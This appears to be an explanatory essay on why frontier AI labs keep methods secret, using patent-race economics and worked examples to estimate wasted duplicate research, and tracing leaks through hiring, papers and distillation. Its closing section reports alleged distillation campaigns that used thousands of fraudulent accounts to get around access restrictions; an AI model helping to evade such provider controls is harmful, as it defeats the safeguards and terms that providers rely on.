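# Duplicated AI Research Under Secrecy: Effects on Progress, Safety and Racing Between Labs

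## What AI labs keep secret and why rivals repeat the work

Duplicated research is work an organisation does to learn something another organisation already knows, including that an approach fails. In artificial intelligence, this happens largely because the companies that build the most capable models keep many of their methods secret. Competitors can use the finished models but cannot see the methods behind them, so they spend time and money finding those methods again.

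Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They compete with Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba.

### Research and the final training run

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the lab runs huge amounts of text and code through the network and gradually adjusts the parameters so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Later stages teach it to follow instructions, use tools and work through hard problems. The final training run produces the model a company releases. It can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months, so a lab wants to identify bad ideas before the run starts.

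Labs therefore do most of their experimenting before the final training run. To test an idea, such as a new way of filtering web pages, a researcher trains one small model with the change and one without it, then compares them. Many ideas fail at this point. Some help a small model but not a large one, so the lab repeats the test at several sizes before trusting the result. Labs also generate artificial training data, rehearse the final run at a smaller scale, and train models they never release. The computing power used for these trials and tests is called experiment compute.

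Outsiders have only rough figures for how the spending divides. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. It relied on press accounts of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors that September, so part of the total was a projection, and it had to guess over how many years OpenAI was spreading its research costs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of that sum. They also estimated that final runs took 22.6% of the $141 million spent by MiniMax and 12.3% of the $216 million spent by Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The margins of error are wide. MiniMax's share,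 for example, drops to about 12% without one family of models whose training cost they had to guess.

The rest of the money paid for artificial data and unreleased models as well as the search for methods. But exploration is a large enough part that, as Denain and Wu point out, a competitor who learns what works could match the result for a fraction of the original cost. Otherwise, the competitor has to pay to repeat much of the exploration.

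Spending on compute for AI development is growing, and the size of a model's final training run is a poor guide to the total. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall, because OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose to about $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed roughly $50 billion to compute of all kinds for 2026.

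### What labs withhold

Frontier labs keep most of their methods private, along with some of their findings about safety. A method here is any knowledge of how to build a better model. This includes the architecture (how large the network is and how its parts connect), the data (which sources a lab uses, in what proportions, and how it cleans them), and the training recipe (the order of the stages and the many settings within each).

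Labs also keep their failed experiments secret. Knowing that an approach has failed saves other researchers from spending time on it, yet even people who campaign for openness rarely ask labs to share these results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) grades AI companies on 100 kinds of information they might give the public, from the sources of their data to the water their final training runs consume. One item covers the total compute a company used, including for experiments, but no item covers what those experiments found.

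An AI company can sell access to a model for years without revealing how it was made. It can also withhold a finished model. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (November 2026), Mills reported that some staff at both companies thought some of their models were too dangerous to release. Rivals cannot test an unreleased model, so they may not know how far behind they are.

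### How publication closed

For most of the 2010s, the leading labs published their research much as universities do. Google's researchers described the transformer, the architecture beneath today's language models, in an open paper in 2017. OpenAI made an exception in 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 for some months because it feared misuse. It did not release the model or training code for GPT-3, but its May 2020 paper still gave the number of parameters (175 billion), the main training settings and the mix of data, which was enough for outside groups to start building similar models.

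The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in March 2023, gives the model's scores on exams and benchmarks but omits its size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as its reasons.

Google DeepMind, long one of the field's most prolific publishers, also began restricting publication, though later. In April 2025 Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris of the *Financial Times* reported that the company had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research*, which recounts the story, adds that former researchers said the company was especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make Google's Gemini models look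 worse than rivals.

In 2025, Wan and colleagues gave 13 companies an average transparency score of 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Training data and training compute were among the most opaque subjects. The two averages are not directly comparable because the researchers had rewritten many of the questions and added new companies. Those changes don't explain the shift in rankings as easily. Among the six companies graded in every edition, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second-to-last in 2025. Some companies also stopped answering questions they had answered before. AI21 Labs, one of the more open developers, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

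There is little sign in 2026 that labs are becoming more open. Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, note that the leading labs do not publish how much compute went into their latest models, and that outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes how new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly lead to private rather than public disclosure.

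AI labs now announce most of their work in blog posts and technical reports rather than scientific papers. 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"), reported a count by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and his team, who looked at all 317 private AI companies that had ever reached a value of $1 billion. More than half had never taken a leading part in a paper. At OpenAI, which has about 4,500 employees, eight people had led five or more papers. The count somewhat overstates how little labs disclose, because it omits blog posts and technical reports, as well as Google, which is not a start-up.

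### The reasons labs give

Competition is the most obvious reason AI labs keep their methods secret. A drug company can publish a discovery and still hold a patent on it, as the AI researcher Nur Ahmed has said, whereas an AI company gains little by describing a technical advance. The transformer has become the usual cautionary example. Google patented parts of it, but the rest of the industry built products on the idea without paying Google for it. Secrecy protects a lab's private lead, the advantage it keeps because rivals lack its methods.

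Two people who knew about the negotiations said Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a large say over what outside safety reviewers could publish, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). They said one reason was the labs' fear that reviewers working inside one lab would carry its secrets to another. One idea under discussion was to ban reviewers from working at two labs at once. OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports and that it usually removes only confidential details. Anthropic said that reviewers it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish.

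Labs also cite misuse and security as reasons for secrecy. Publishing a method might help someone build a dangerous system, and publishing how a model's safeguards failed might help an attacker get past them. These concerns are real, and they are hard to rebut for a working attack on a model already in public use. They explain less well why labs keep ordinary training methods secret, because a lab worried only about misuse could still share a technique privately with two or three trusted rivals. Labs have agreed to warn each other about threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But commercial advantage is probably the main reason they withhold the data mixtures and training settings that would save a competitor money.

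### Three forms of duplicated research

A lab can repeat a rival's failures as well as its successes, and repeated failures are much harder to observe from outside. Suppose a lab discovers that presenting its training data in a certain order saves a fifth of the computing power, and that it also tried four other orderings and dropped them. A rival that finds the same trick eight months later through its own experiments has repeated a success. If it also works through the four dropped orderings, it has repeated failures. A strong new model is at least a hint that its makers found something, but a failed experiment doesn't show up in any product, and the lab that ran it has no reason to announce it.

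Parallel attempts, in which several labs work at once on a problem none of them has solved, fit the definition of duplicated research only loosely. At first, no lab is spending effort to learn what a rival already knows. The attempts may also differ usefully, and one may succeed where another fails. They become duplicated research in the strict sense once one lab finds the answer, or establishes that its route won't lead to one, and keeps this secret while the others carry on. If labs published openly, they would still make parallel attempts because they would compete to be first, but they would end them sooner.

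### Disclosing methods and disclosing progress

A lab that wants to be more open can disclose its methods, by explaining how it achieved a result, or just its progress, by saying how capable its systems are without explaining how it built them. The GPT-4 report disclosed progress and almost nothing about methods. Much of the transparency that lab leaders now promise is also about progress. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that the company wanted to be "extremely transparent" so that people could "get a sense of where the technology is" (quoted by Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler). OpenAI could fully keep that promise without publishing any of its training code.

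Learning a lab's method saves a rival experiments. Learning only that the lab has made progress saves fewer, but still helps. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a possible "four minute mile" effect, in which one lab's breakthrough convinces others that they can match it, so they put a lot of effort into doing so. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and several other labs produced their own within months. This example doesn't isolate the effect, because OpenAI had also said that it used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which gave rivals a clue about its method.

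News of progress also changes how a rival judges its own position. A lab that learns it is far behind may speed up or give up, and one that learns it is comfortably ahead may spend longer on testing. A recipe changes what a lab can build with the chips it has, regardless of where it thought it stood.

Some facts belong partly to both kinds. For example, a competitor couldn't copy a model just from knowing how much compute went into it, but could compare that figure with the model's test scores to judge how much of the maker's advantage comes from better methods and how much from more chips.

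### What is in dispute

People who worry about secrecy at AI labs ask three different questions. Does duplicated research slow the growth of capabilities (what AI models can do)? Does it use up researchers and computing power that could have gone into safety? Does the secrecy that causes it intensify racing, in which labs develop AI faster, or with less safety work, than they would if they decided together?

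The answers can conflict. Repeating a rival's experiment uses chips and months that could have gone to a new one, which ought to slow the whole field. Someone who thinks capabilities are already growing too fast could welcome the slowdown, but might regret the waste if the chips would otherwise have gone to safety tests. However, a lab that saves money on experiments could spend it on a larger model instead.

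If secrecy makes a private lead more valuable, labs may spend more in total racing to get one. Each dollar would buy less progress, but labs would be spending more, so the field as a whole could move slower or faster than under open publication. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a related point to 许 about Ioannidis's count, saying that freely published research and secret research could each hasten the arrival of models that cause serious social and safety problems.

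## Why rivals fund the same search, and how much of it is waste

Economists typically model firms searching for the same discovery as being in a patent race, where the first to find it gets the exclusive right to use it. Most of these models date from around 1980. They explain why competing firms spend more than they would if they set their budgets together, and why an extra competitor can push each firm's spending up or down. They barely cover failures that firms keep secret, which later models include.

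### Paying to be first

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled a race that much of the later work builds on. Several identical firms compete for a single prize of known value, which goes entirely to the first firm to make the invention. Each firm chooses how much to invest and pays it all at the start. That investment determines the firm's hazard rate, which is its chance of success per unit of time if it hasn't succeeded yet. A firm with a hazard rate of 0.5 a year has about a 4% chance of making the invention in the next month.

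The firms' luck is independent, so their hazard rates add up. A firm with a rate of 0.5 a year would wait two years on average for success, but two such firms would wait only one year for the first success between them. Write V for the value of the prize, r for the yearly discount rate (how much less a payment is worth for arriving a year later), x for the firm's investment, h for the hazard rate it buys, and a for the combined hazard rate of all its rivals. The firm's expected profit is then

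Vh / (a + h + r) − x

The fraction is the value of the prize, discounted for the wait and for the chance that a rival wins it first. Each firm chooses the x that maximizes this profit, taking its rivals' choices as given.

Loury showed that, for any fixed number of competing firms, each one invests more than is best for the group. A firm that raises its own chance of making the discovery at any given moment lowers its rivals' chances of winning. It counts a prize taken from a rival as a gain, but the group gains nothing from the transfer. Suppose the prize is worth 10, the discount rate is 10% a year, and extra investment lets one firm win today when a rival would otherwise have won in a month. The firm gains 10, but the two firms together gain only a month's interest on 10, or about 0.08.

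The same reasoning applies to the decision to enter the race. A newcomer counts everything it expects to win, although part of that comes out of the other firms' expected winnings. Loury found that if research is more efficient above some minimum size, firms keep entering until none expects a profit. By then there are too many firms, each working below its most efficient scale.

Calling the spending "too much" assumes that the prize equals the full value of the invention. Many inventions also benefit people who never pay the inventor, so spending that is excessive for the firms may still be worthwhile for everybody else. If an invention harms bystanders, the spending is less worthwhile for society than for the firms.

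Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, compared a competitive market with an economy whose planner decides how many laboratories there should be and how fast each should work. They found that competition in research speeds up innovation, and that a market may research faster than is best for society while taking too few risks. Vickers (1985), in his doctoral thesis *Patent Races and Market Structure*, notes that their model assumes each firm ignores its own effect on the overall speed of the race. Under that assumption, each firm works at an efficient scale, and the market can end up with either more or fewer firms than the planner would choose.

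### A worked example with running costs

Research budgets are rarely a single payment at the start. Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reformulation also titled *Market Structure and Innovation*, let each firm pay a running cost until somebody wins. There may be a fixed fee to join as well, but without one the expected profit becomes

(Vh − x) / (a + h + r)

where x is now spending per year. Take two labs, a prize of 10 and a discount rate of 0.1 a year, and let a lab that spends x a year have a hazard rate of √x. Spending 1 a year then buys a rate of one discovery a year, and it takes 4 a year to double that.

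Since x is h², each lab wants the largest possible value of (10h − h²) / (0.1 + h + a). Setting the derivative to zero gives (10 − 2h)(0.1 + h + a) = 10h − h². The labs are identical, so a equals h, and the equation reduces to 3h² − 9.8h − 1 = 0. The solution is h ≈ 3.37, so each lab spends about 11.3 a year.

A single planner setting both budgets to maximize the labs' joint profit, (20h − 2h²) / (0.1 + 2h), would choose the h that solves h² + 0.1h − 0.5 = 0. That gives h ≈ 0.66, with each lab spending about 0.43 a year. The table also includes a single lab with no competitor, for comparison.

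| | Spending per lab, per year | Expected wait for the discovery | Expected total spending | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rival labs | 11.3 | 1.8 months | 3.4 | 6.5 |
| Two labs, one planner | 0.43 | 9.1 months | 0.66 | 8.7 |
| One lab alone | 0.82 | 13.3 months | 0.90 | 8.2 |

The rivals finish about five times sooner than the planner's labs and spend about five times as much. Finishing sooner raises the present value of the prize from 9.3 to 9.9, but it also raises the present value of the cost from 0.6 to 3.3. The two rivals together are even worth less than a single lab with no competitor. A race can therefore waste money and still be very fast, so evidence of waste alone doesn't show that labs are moving slowly.

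The loss depends heavily on how urgent the prize is. At a discount rate of 0.1, racing destroys about a quarter of the joint value. At a rate of 1, the planner also wants to move quickly, so the rivals work only about twice as fast as the planner would have them, and the loss falls to about 12%. A yearly chance that a better idea makes the search pointless has the same effect as a higher discount rate. Because AI moves quickly, the higher rate may be more realistic, which would make the race less wasteful than the table suggests.

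### What another rival does to each lab's budget

In Loury's model, adding a firm to a race that already has at least two makes each firm invest less, whereas in Lee and Wilde's model, adding a firm makes each one spend at a higher rate. These results conflict less than they appear to.

When firms pay for research up front, another competitor joining an existing race lowers each firm's chance of winning, so each invests less. If the labs in the example had to pay once at the start, with h² as the one-time cost of a hazard rate h, each of two rivals would invest 1.25 and each of three would invest 1.09. A lab with no competitor would invest only 0.53, so the first rival increases a lab's investment. Total investment still rises from 2.5 to 3.3 when the third lab joins, and the discovery comes sooner.

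When a firm pays for research as it goes, its gain from winning now is the prize minus the value of still being in the race. In the example, that value is 3.3 to each lab when there are two labs and 2.0 when there are three. Because each lab gives up less by ending a more crowded race, it tries harder to win now, and its yearly spending rises from 11.3 with two labs to 16.1 with three.

Those figures aren't quite comparable, though, because one is a total and the other is a rate. Vickers repeats the economist Jennifer Reinganum's point that a firm can spend faster and still spend less overall because the race ends sooner. In the example, adding a third lab lowers each lab's expected spending over the whole race from 1.7 to 1.3, even though its yearly spending rises by over 40%.

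AI labs have both up-front and running costs. OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 resemble Loury's up-front payment, except that a lab can move its chips to another project once a search is over. Researchers' salaries are closer to Lee and Wilde's running cost. Vickers modelled firms with both fixed equipment and staff whom they pay until the race ends, and found that an extra firm could either raise or lower the others' spending. A claim that one more frontier lab must make the others spend more, or less, therefore needs an argument about which costs they can still avoid.

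### Failures that nobody reports

None of the waste in the table comes from repeating an experiment, because each lab's chance of success depends only on its current spending, and the labs do not work through a list of ideas that could overlap. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, an article in the *Economic Journal*, makes a related criticism of the early literature, which it says discussed how to divide resources among projects but only partly addressed which strategies to pursue.

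Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, model two firms that start on a risky line of research, which may lead to a valuable invention or to a dead end. Each firm can switch to a safe line with a smaller but certain reward, although it still has to wait for the result. Only the first firm to succeed on a line gets paid for it. A firm can see its rival's success, because the rival patents or publishes it, but not which line the rival is working on or whether it has hit a dead end.

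A firm that discovers the risky line of research is a dead end switches to the safe one without telling its rival, because a rival that knew would follow and compete for the safe reward. The rival therefore carries on with research that cannot succeed. In the version of the model where a planner can see everything, both firms work on the risky line until one of them gets a result, good or bad, and then both move on.

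Secrecy also makes firms give up on good ideas. The longer a firm hears nothing from its rival, the more it suspects that the rival has found a dead end and left, since a success would have been public. If the firm starts out giving the risky line a probability μ of being good, and its rival gets results at rate λ, then after a time t with no news from either firm the probability has dropped to

μ / (1 + (1 − μ)λt)

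The firm's own lack of results doesn't enter the formula, because in this model good and bad results arrive equally fast. The less productive firm eventually abandons the risky line, even if the line is good and nobody has found anything wrong with it, while the more productive firm stays until it learns whether the line is good.

Akcigit and Liu estimated the size of the problem using numbers chosen to resemble drug development. The risky line had about a 17% chance of being good, with a reward of $1.4 billion, against $87 million for the safe line. The less productive firm gave up after 36 months without news, by which time its estimate of that chance had fallen below 6%. Under secrecy, the two firms together spent 14.9 years of research on the risky line for each successful drug, at an average cost of $499 million, compared with 11 years and $382 million under full sharing. Secrecy reduced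 the firms' combined value by 12% to 13%. Nearly all of the loss came from work on known dead ends, though Akcigit and Liu caution that early abandonment would matter more if one counted the patients who wait longer for a drug.

These results come from simulations with drug-industry inputs, and nobody has measured the equivalent for AI. The effects are also smaller than some claims about duplicated failures suggest. In their introduction, Akcigit and Liu attribute most of the billion dollars and ten to fifteen years behind a new drug to firms repeating each other's early failures, but in their simulation full sharing saves roughly a quarter of the time and money.

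Their most surprising result is that the loss barely depends on how much is at stake. Even if the safe line is worth only $1 more than it costs, each firm still prefers to hide its dead ends, and together the two firms lose $19.3 million. With nothing at stake, they would have no reason to hide anything. This sharp jump depends on disclosure being free. Writing up a failed experiment takes a researcher's time, so a real lab might well keep quiet even without a competitor.

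*Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models similar harm from silence. Two firms work on a two-stage project whose first stage may be impossible. A firm that solves the first stage early discloses the solution and collects the reward, but one that solves it later stays silent, hoping its rival will soon give up. If the first stage is likely to be solvable but research is expensive, the project is more likely to be finished when one firm works on it alone, because two firms discourage each other and quit too soon.

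Akcigit and Liu's remedy is for firms to report their dead ends to a neutral body and pay each other for the information. When the safe line is worth $10 million after costs, payments of $4.7 million to the weaker firm and $1.8 million to the stronger one are enough to make both report at once, and recover about $22 million in value. The neutral body helps because a buyer who has already seen the information has no reason to pay for it. The scheme also needs failures that outsiders can verify, which could be difficult in AI, where an idea may fail because it is bad or because someone implemented it badly.

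### Ten candidate methods

A smaller example separates the waste caused by hiding failures from the waste caused by hiding the answer. Two labs know that exactly one of ten candidate methods works, but have no idea which is most likely to. Each lab can test one method a month, and every test gives a clear result.

If they share results, they never test the same method twice, so they get through two methods a month. The working method is equally likely to be anywhere on their list, so they are equally likely to find it in any of the first five months. Finding it takes an average of 3 months and 6 tests.

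If they keep everything secret, each lab works through the ten in its own random order. The chance that neither has found the answer before month t is ((11 − t)/10)². Adding this up for months 1 to 10 gives an average of 3.85 months until the first success. Each lab needs 5.5 tests on average to find the method, so together they run an average of 11 tests before both have it.

Without sharing, the first success comes only about four weeks later, but the number of tests almost doubles. By the time one lab succeeds, the two have run 7.7 tests on average, 1.7 more than with sharing, because they hide their failures from each other. The other lab then runs another 3.3 tests on average to find an answer its rival already has. In this example, hiding the success adds about twice as many tests as hiding the failures, but those tests don't delay the first discovery.

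If the winner announced only that it had succeeded, the loser would save no tests, because it already knew that one of the ten methods worked. The news could have a "four minute mile" effect only if the labs had doubted that any of the methods worked.

Labs that read the same papers probably rank many ideas similarly, so assuming a random order understates the waste. If both labs tried the ten methods in exactly the same order, they would always find the answer at the same time, after 5.5 months on average. One lab working alone would take just as long, so the second lab's spending would not speed up the search.

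### When parallel research is useful

Having two labs can be worthwhile even when they pursue the same thing. In the patent-race example, a planner would slow both rivals down a great deal but still fund both, because money has diminishing returns within each lab. The planner's total budget of 0.87 a year would produce a hazard rate of about 0.93 in a single lab, but 1.32 when split between two.

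The benefit depends on the attempts being independent. A second attempt adds less if the same hidden obstacle would defeat both labs, or the same trick would make both succeed. Vickers extended the early models to allow the firms' luck to be correlated, and found that fewer firms stayed active in the race as the correlation rose. Those that stayed could spend more, but only under some conditions. If two teams train nearly the same kind of network on nearly the same data, their luck might be much more correlated than their separate budgets suggest.

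Labs benefit from trying different approaches even if they don't communicate. Suppose one lab starts at the top of the list of ten candidate methods and the other starts at the bottom. One of them finds the answer after 3.0 months on average, exactly as fast as if they shared every result. Competition can encourage such variety. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) cites several models in which stronger competition makes firms choose more diverse strategies and reduces duplication. Dasgupta and Stiglitz's finding that markets may take too little risk points the other way. Variety also solves only part of the problem, because the lab that starts at the wrong end of the list has to keep searching until it finds the method itself.

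Repeating a test can also be worthwhile when the result might be wrong. Suppose an idea has an even chance of working, and a test misses one in five of the ideas that work but never passes a bad one. After one failed test, there is a 17% chance that the idea is good. After a second, independent failure, the chance drops to about 4%. Small AI experiments can make a bad idea look good or a good one look bad, and one lab's code may contain a mistake that another lab's wouldn't. A second test is probably worth the money before a lab bases an expensive training run on the result or abandons a promising approach.

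But secrecy removes much of this benefit. If two labs each test the idea and tell nobody, each has evidence from only one test and is left with the 17% doubt, even though together they have paid for a replication. Scientists who repeat a published experiment are better off because they can compare their results with the original ones.

### How AI labs differ from firms in a patent race

A patent race ends with one winner, whereas AI labs compete for a long series of improvements. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, therefore model AI developers without a final prize. In their model, a firm's profit at every moment rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A lab that loses one round usually still needs the winner's discovery, or a substitute for it, to compete in the next, so it can't simply close the project as a beaten drug company might.

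Leads also carry over from one improvement to the next. The early models leave this out, since past effort has no effect on a firm's chance of success, and Vickers remarks that strictly speaking they are not models of races. Vickers also analysed versions with several stages, in which firms try hardest when they are close together and ease off once one has a clear lead. Over a sequence of separate inventions, fierce competition for customers tended to make one firm increasingly dominant, while milder competition let the laggard regain ground. Both patterns seem possible in AI.

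Patents also stop some duplication that continues among AI labs. A patent publishes the invention, so rivals learn that the race is over, and it bars them from selling the same thing. In Lee and Wilde's model, every firm stops spending as soon as one succeeds. In Akcigit and Liu's model, too, successes are public and only failures stay hidden. A frontier lab often keeps both secret, and its rival is free to use the same method if it can find it, so the rival has reason to keep searching after the first lab has succeeded. The models leave out this kind of repeated work, such as the 3.3 extra tests in the ten-method example, so they probably understate how much work AI labs duplicate.

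They may overstate how hard the labs race, however, because an AI lab that comes second can still earn something from the discovery. In the earlier example, two labs compete for a prize of 10. If the loser can copy the method for free and ends up with 3 of the 10, each lab spends about 2.0 a year instead of 11.3, and their joint value rises from 6.5 to 8.3, close to the planner's 8.7. Labs overspend because of the gap between winning and losing, which shrinks from 10 to 4 when the winner gets 7 and the loser gets 3.

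Copying can also reduce spending too much. If the loser gets half of the prize, each lab spends only about 0.14 a year, a third of what the planner would choose, because each would rather wait for the other to pay for the discovery. The expected wait rises to 16 months, longer than for a single lab that keeps the whole prize. The labs are still better off than in the all-or-nothing race, with a joint value of 8.5, but anyone who wanted the discovery quickly would be worse off. In practice, copying costs money, and the more of the search a losing lab has to pay for again, the closer the two labs come to the original race.

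## How knowledge gets out despite secrecy

Secrecy usually delays rivals rather than stopping them. For *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American manufacturers in 13 industries how soon competitors learned about their new products and processes. Competitors typically heard about a decision to develop one within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product worked within about a year. Processes leaked somewhat more slowly, since a competitor can buy a product and take it apart but has to learn about a factory's methods some other way.

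A training method is more like a factory process than a product. Mansfield's figures are firms' own estimates, and they measure when information reached a competitor, not when the competitor could use it. Even so, a year would be slow for AI. Leaks reduce duplicated research only if they arrive while a rival is still searching. In the ten-method example above, the slower lab finds the answer an average of about three months after the faster one, and never more than nine months after, so a leak that took a year would save it no work.

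### Proof that something is possible

A lab that demonstrates a new ability can set off the "four minute mile" effect, in which rivals learn that the ability is achievable. They still have to work out the method, but they can drop less promising directions, and their researchers can more easily persuade managers to fund the attempt.

GPT-3 is a well-studied case. It was mostly GPT-2 made over a hundred times bigger, so the news in 2020 was less about a new technique than about how well the larger model worked. One researcher who traced how similar models spread guessed that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on large language models by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told him that colleagues had already begun building larger models, but GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

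Proof of possibility can't account for all of the six months. OpenAI's paper also described much of the method, and people at other labs may have heard about the model early, since it had probably finished training about seven months before the paper came out. The estimate doesn't separate these influences. Public excitement does seem to have come from seeing the model work, since it surged when people began posting examples of what GPT-3 could do, some time after the paper appeared.

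### Staff who change employers

A researcher who moves to a rival can bring knowledge that can't be learned from any product, including which experiments failed. Someone who spent a year on four ways of ordering training data that didn't work can advise a new employer against them on the first day, without copying any files. The employer can then avoid repeating failed experiments, which are the hardest part of the search to learn about from outside.

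Top researchers change employers often. According to the Axios article *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, Google lost two of its best-known researchers in one month of 2026. Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures with AI, went to Anthropic. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up she co-founded, and reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve later ones. She was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year.

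These departures also disrupt the labs people leave. Projects stall, and a team may have to rediscover what only its former member knew. A move therefore saves the new lab some duplicated work but may create a little at the old one, though nobody seems to have measured either effect.

Companies have begun suing over what departing employees take with them. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of taking confidential files about its Grok models before starting a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI was hiring xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets, which OpenAI denied. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because xAI had described what its former employees did but not enough about what OpenAI did. The judge allowed xAI to amend the complaint.

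Apple is also suing. It isn't a frontier lab, but it has lost more than 400 employees to OpenAI. Axios reports that Apple accuses OpenAI of using Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of job applicants. If that is right, knowledge can leak during a job interview even if the applicant never changes employer.

Lawsuits probably work better against employees who take files to a rival than against those who use what they learned at their old job. A company can show that somebody downloaded source code, but it would struggle to prove that a rival skipped an experiment because one of the company's former employees advised against it.

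### Informal talk

Researchers at competing labs attend the same conferences, have former colleagues in common and, in San Francisco, live in the same neighbourhoods. News spreads faster through conversation than through publication and can include failures, but people tend to pass on hints rather than working code. A rival that hears an approach is going well may avoid trying several alternatives, but it will still need weeks of adjustment to make the approach work on its own systems.

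Most evidence that people talk about secret work is anecdotal, since they have good reasons not to record it, but some of this talk reaches the press. In early 2020 the journalist Karen Hao reported that OpenAI's next big project was a system trained on images and text. This was apparently DALL-E, which makes pictures from written descriptions, or an early version of it. OpenAI announced DALL-E 11 months later.

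### Papers and open models

A paper can give rivals the method itself on the day it appears. DeepSeek's publications describe multi-head latent attention, which compresses the record a model keeps of earlier text so that long documents take less memory to process. They also describe group relative policy optimization, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model answers the same question several times and each answer is scored against the others, so training doesn't need a separate network to estimate how well the model is doing. A rival that adopts either technique still has to test it at its own scale, but it starts with a method that has already worked for another lab.

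Published software helps in the same way. OpenAI didn't release the code that split GPT-3 across many chips, so researchers at Nvidia spent time building their own and published it. Meta and AI21 Labs then used Nvidia's code to build models of similar size to GPT-3. Each such release makes the next attempt easier, even if the first lab discloses nothing more.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its finished parameters. Others can run the model, modify it and use it to generate training data, which spares them the cost of the final training run. They usually learn much less about the data the model was trained on or the failed experiments. A rival can therefore save a great deal of money by using an open-weight model without learning how to build a better one.

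### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as a cheap way to transfer skills, and labs routinely do it with their own models to make smaller versions for customers. A rival can distill a lab's model by sending it thousands or millions of questions, saving the answers and training its own model to give similar ones. The rival can also have the lab's model grade answers or invent practice tasks.

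Strictly, distillation means training a model on the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next word. Customers normally see only the words the teacher outputs, so rivals who train on them are doing something closer to buying artificial training data. They gain some of the teacher's abilities but don't learn the method that produced them.

Epoch AI tried to estimate how much computing power distillation saves. Smaller models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1 reached good scores with several times less initial training compute on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and at least a hundred times less on MATH, a set of competition problems. The gap between those figures suggests that a single test can mislead. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size across several tests after training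 on a sixth as much text, although other improvements contributed. Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad abilities several-fold.

Small students lose much of what the teacher can do. On AIME, a difficult school mathematics contest, the teacher R1 scored 79.8%, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

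Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, is more doubtful in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He thinks distillation can help a lab catch up quickly in an area where it has no training system of its own, but that adding a rival's outputs sometimes makes a model worse for reasons that are hard to predict. Distillation also can't replace large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts. A lab needs the chips and software to generate those attempts, no matter how good the model it distills from.

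### The accusations of 2026

The most detailed public claims about distillation between rivals come from companies that say their own models were distilled. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in violation of its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China.

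| Lab | Exchanges alleged | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, alternatives to politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

Anthropic said it had linked the accounts to the labs through IP addresses, request metadata and other technical signs. It said the metadata in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. If so, a lab can begin distilling a model within a day of its release.

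None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. That same month, according to the law and policy website Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' outputs.

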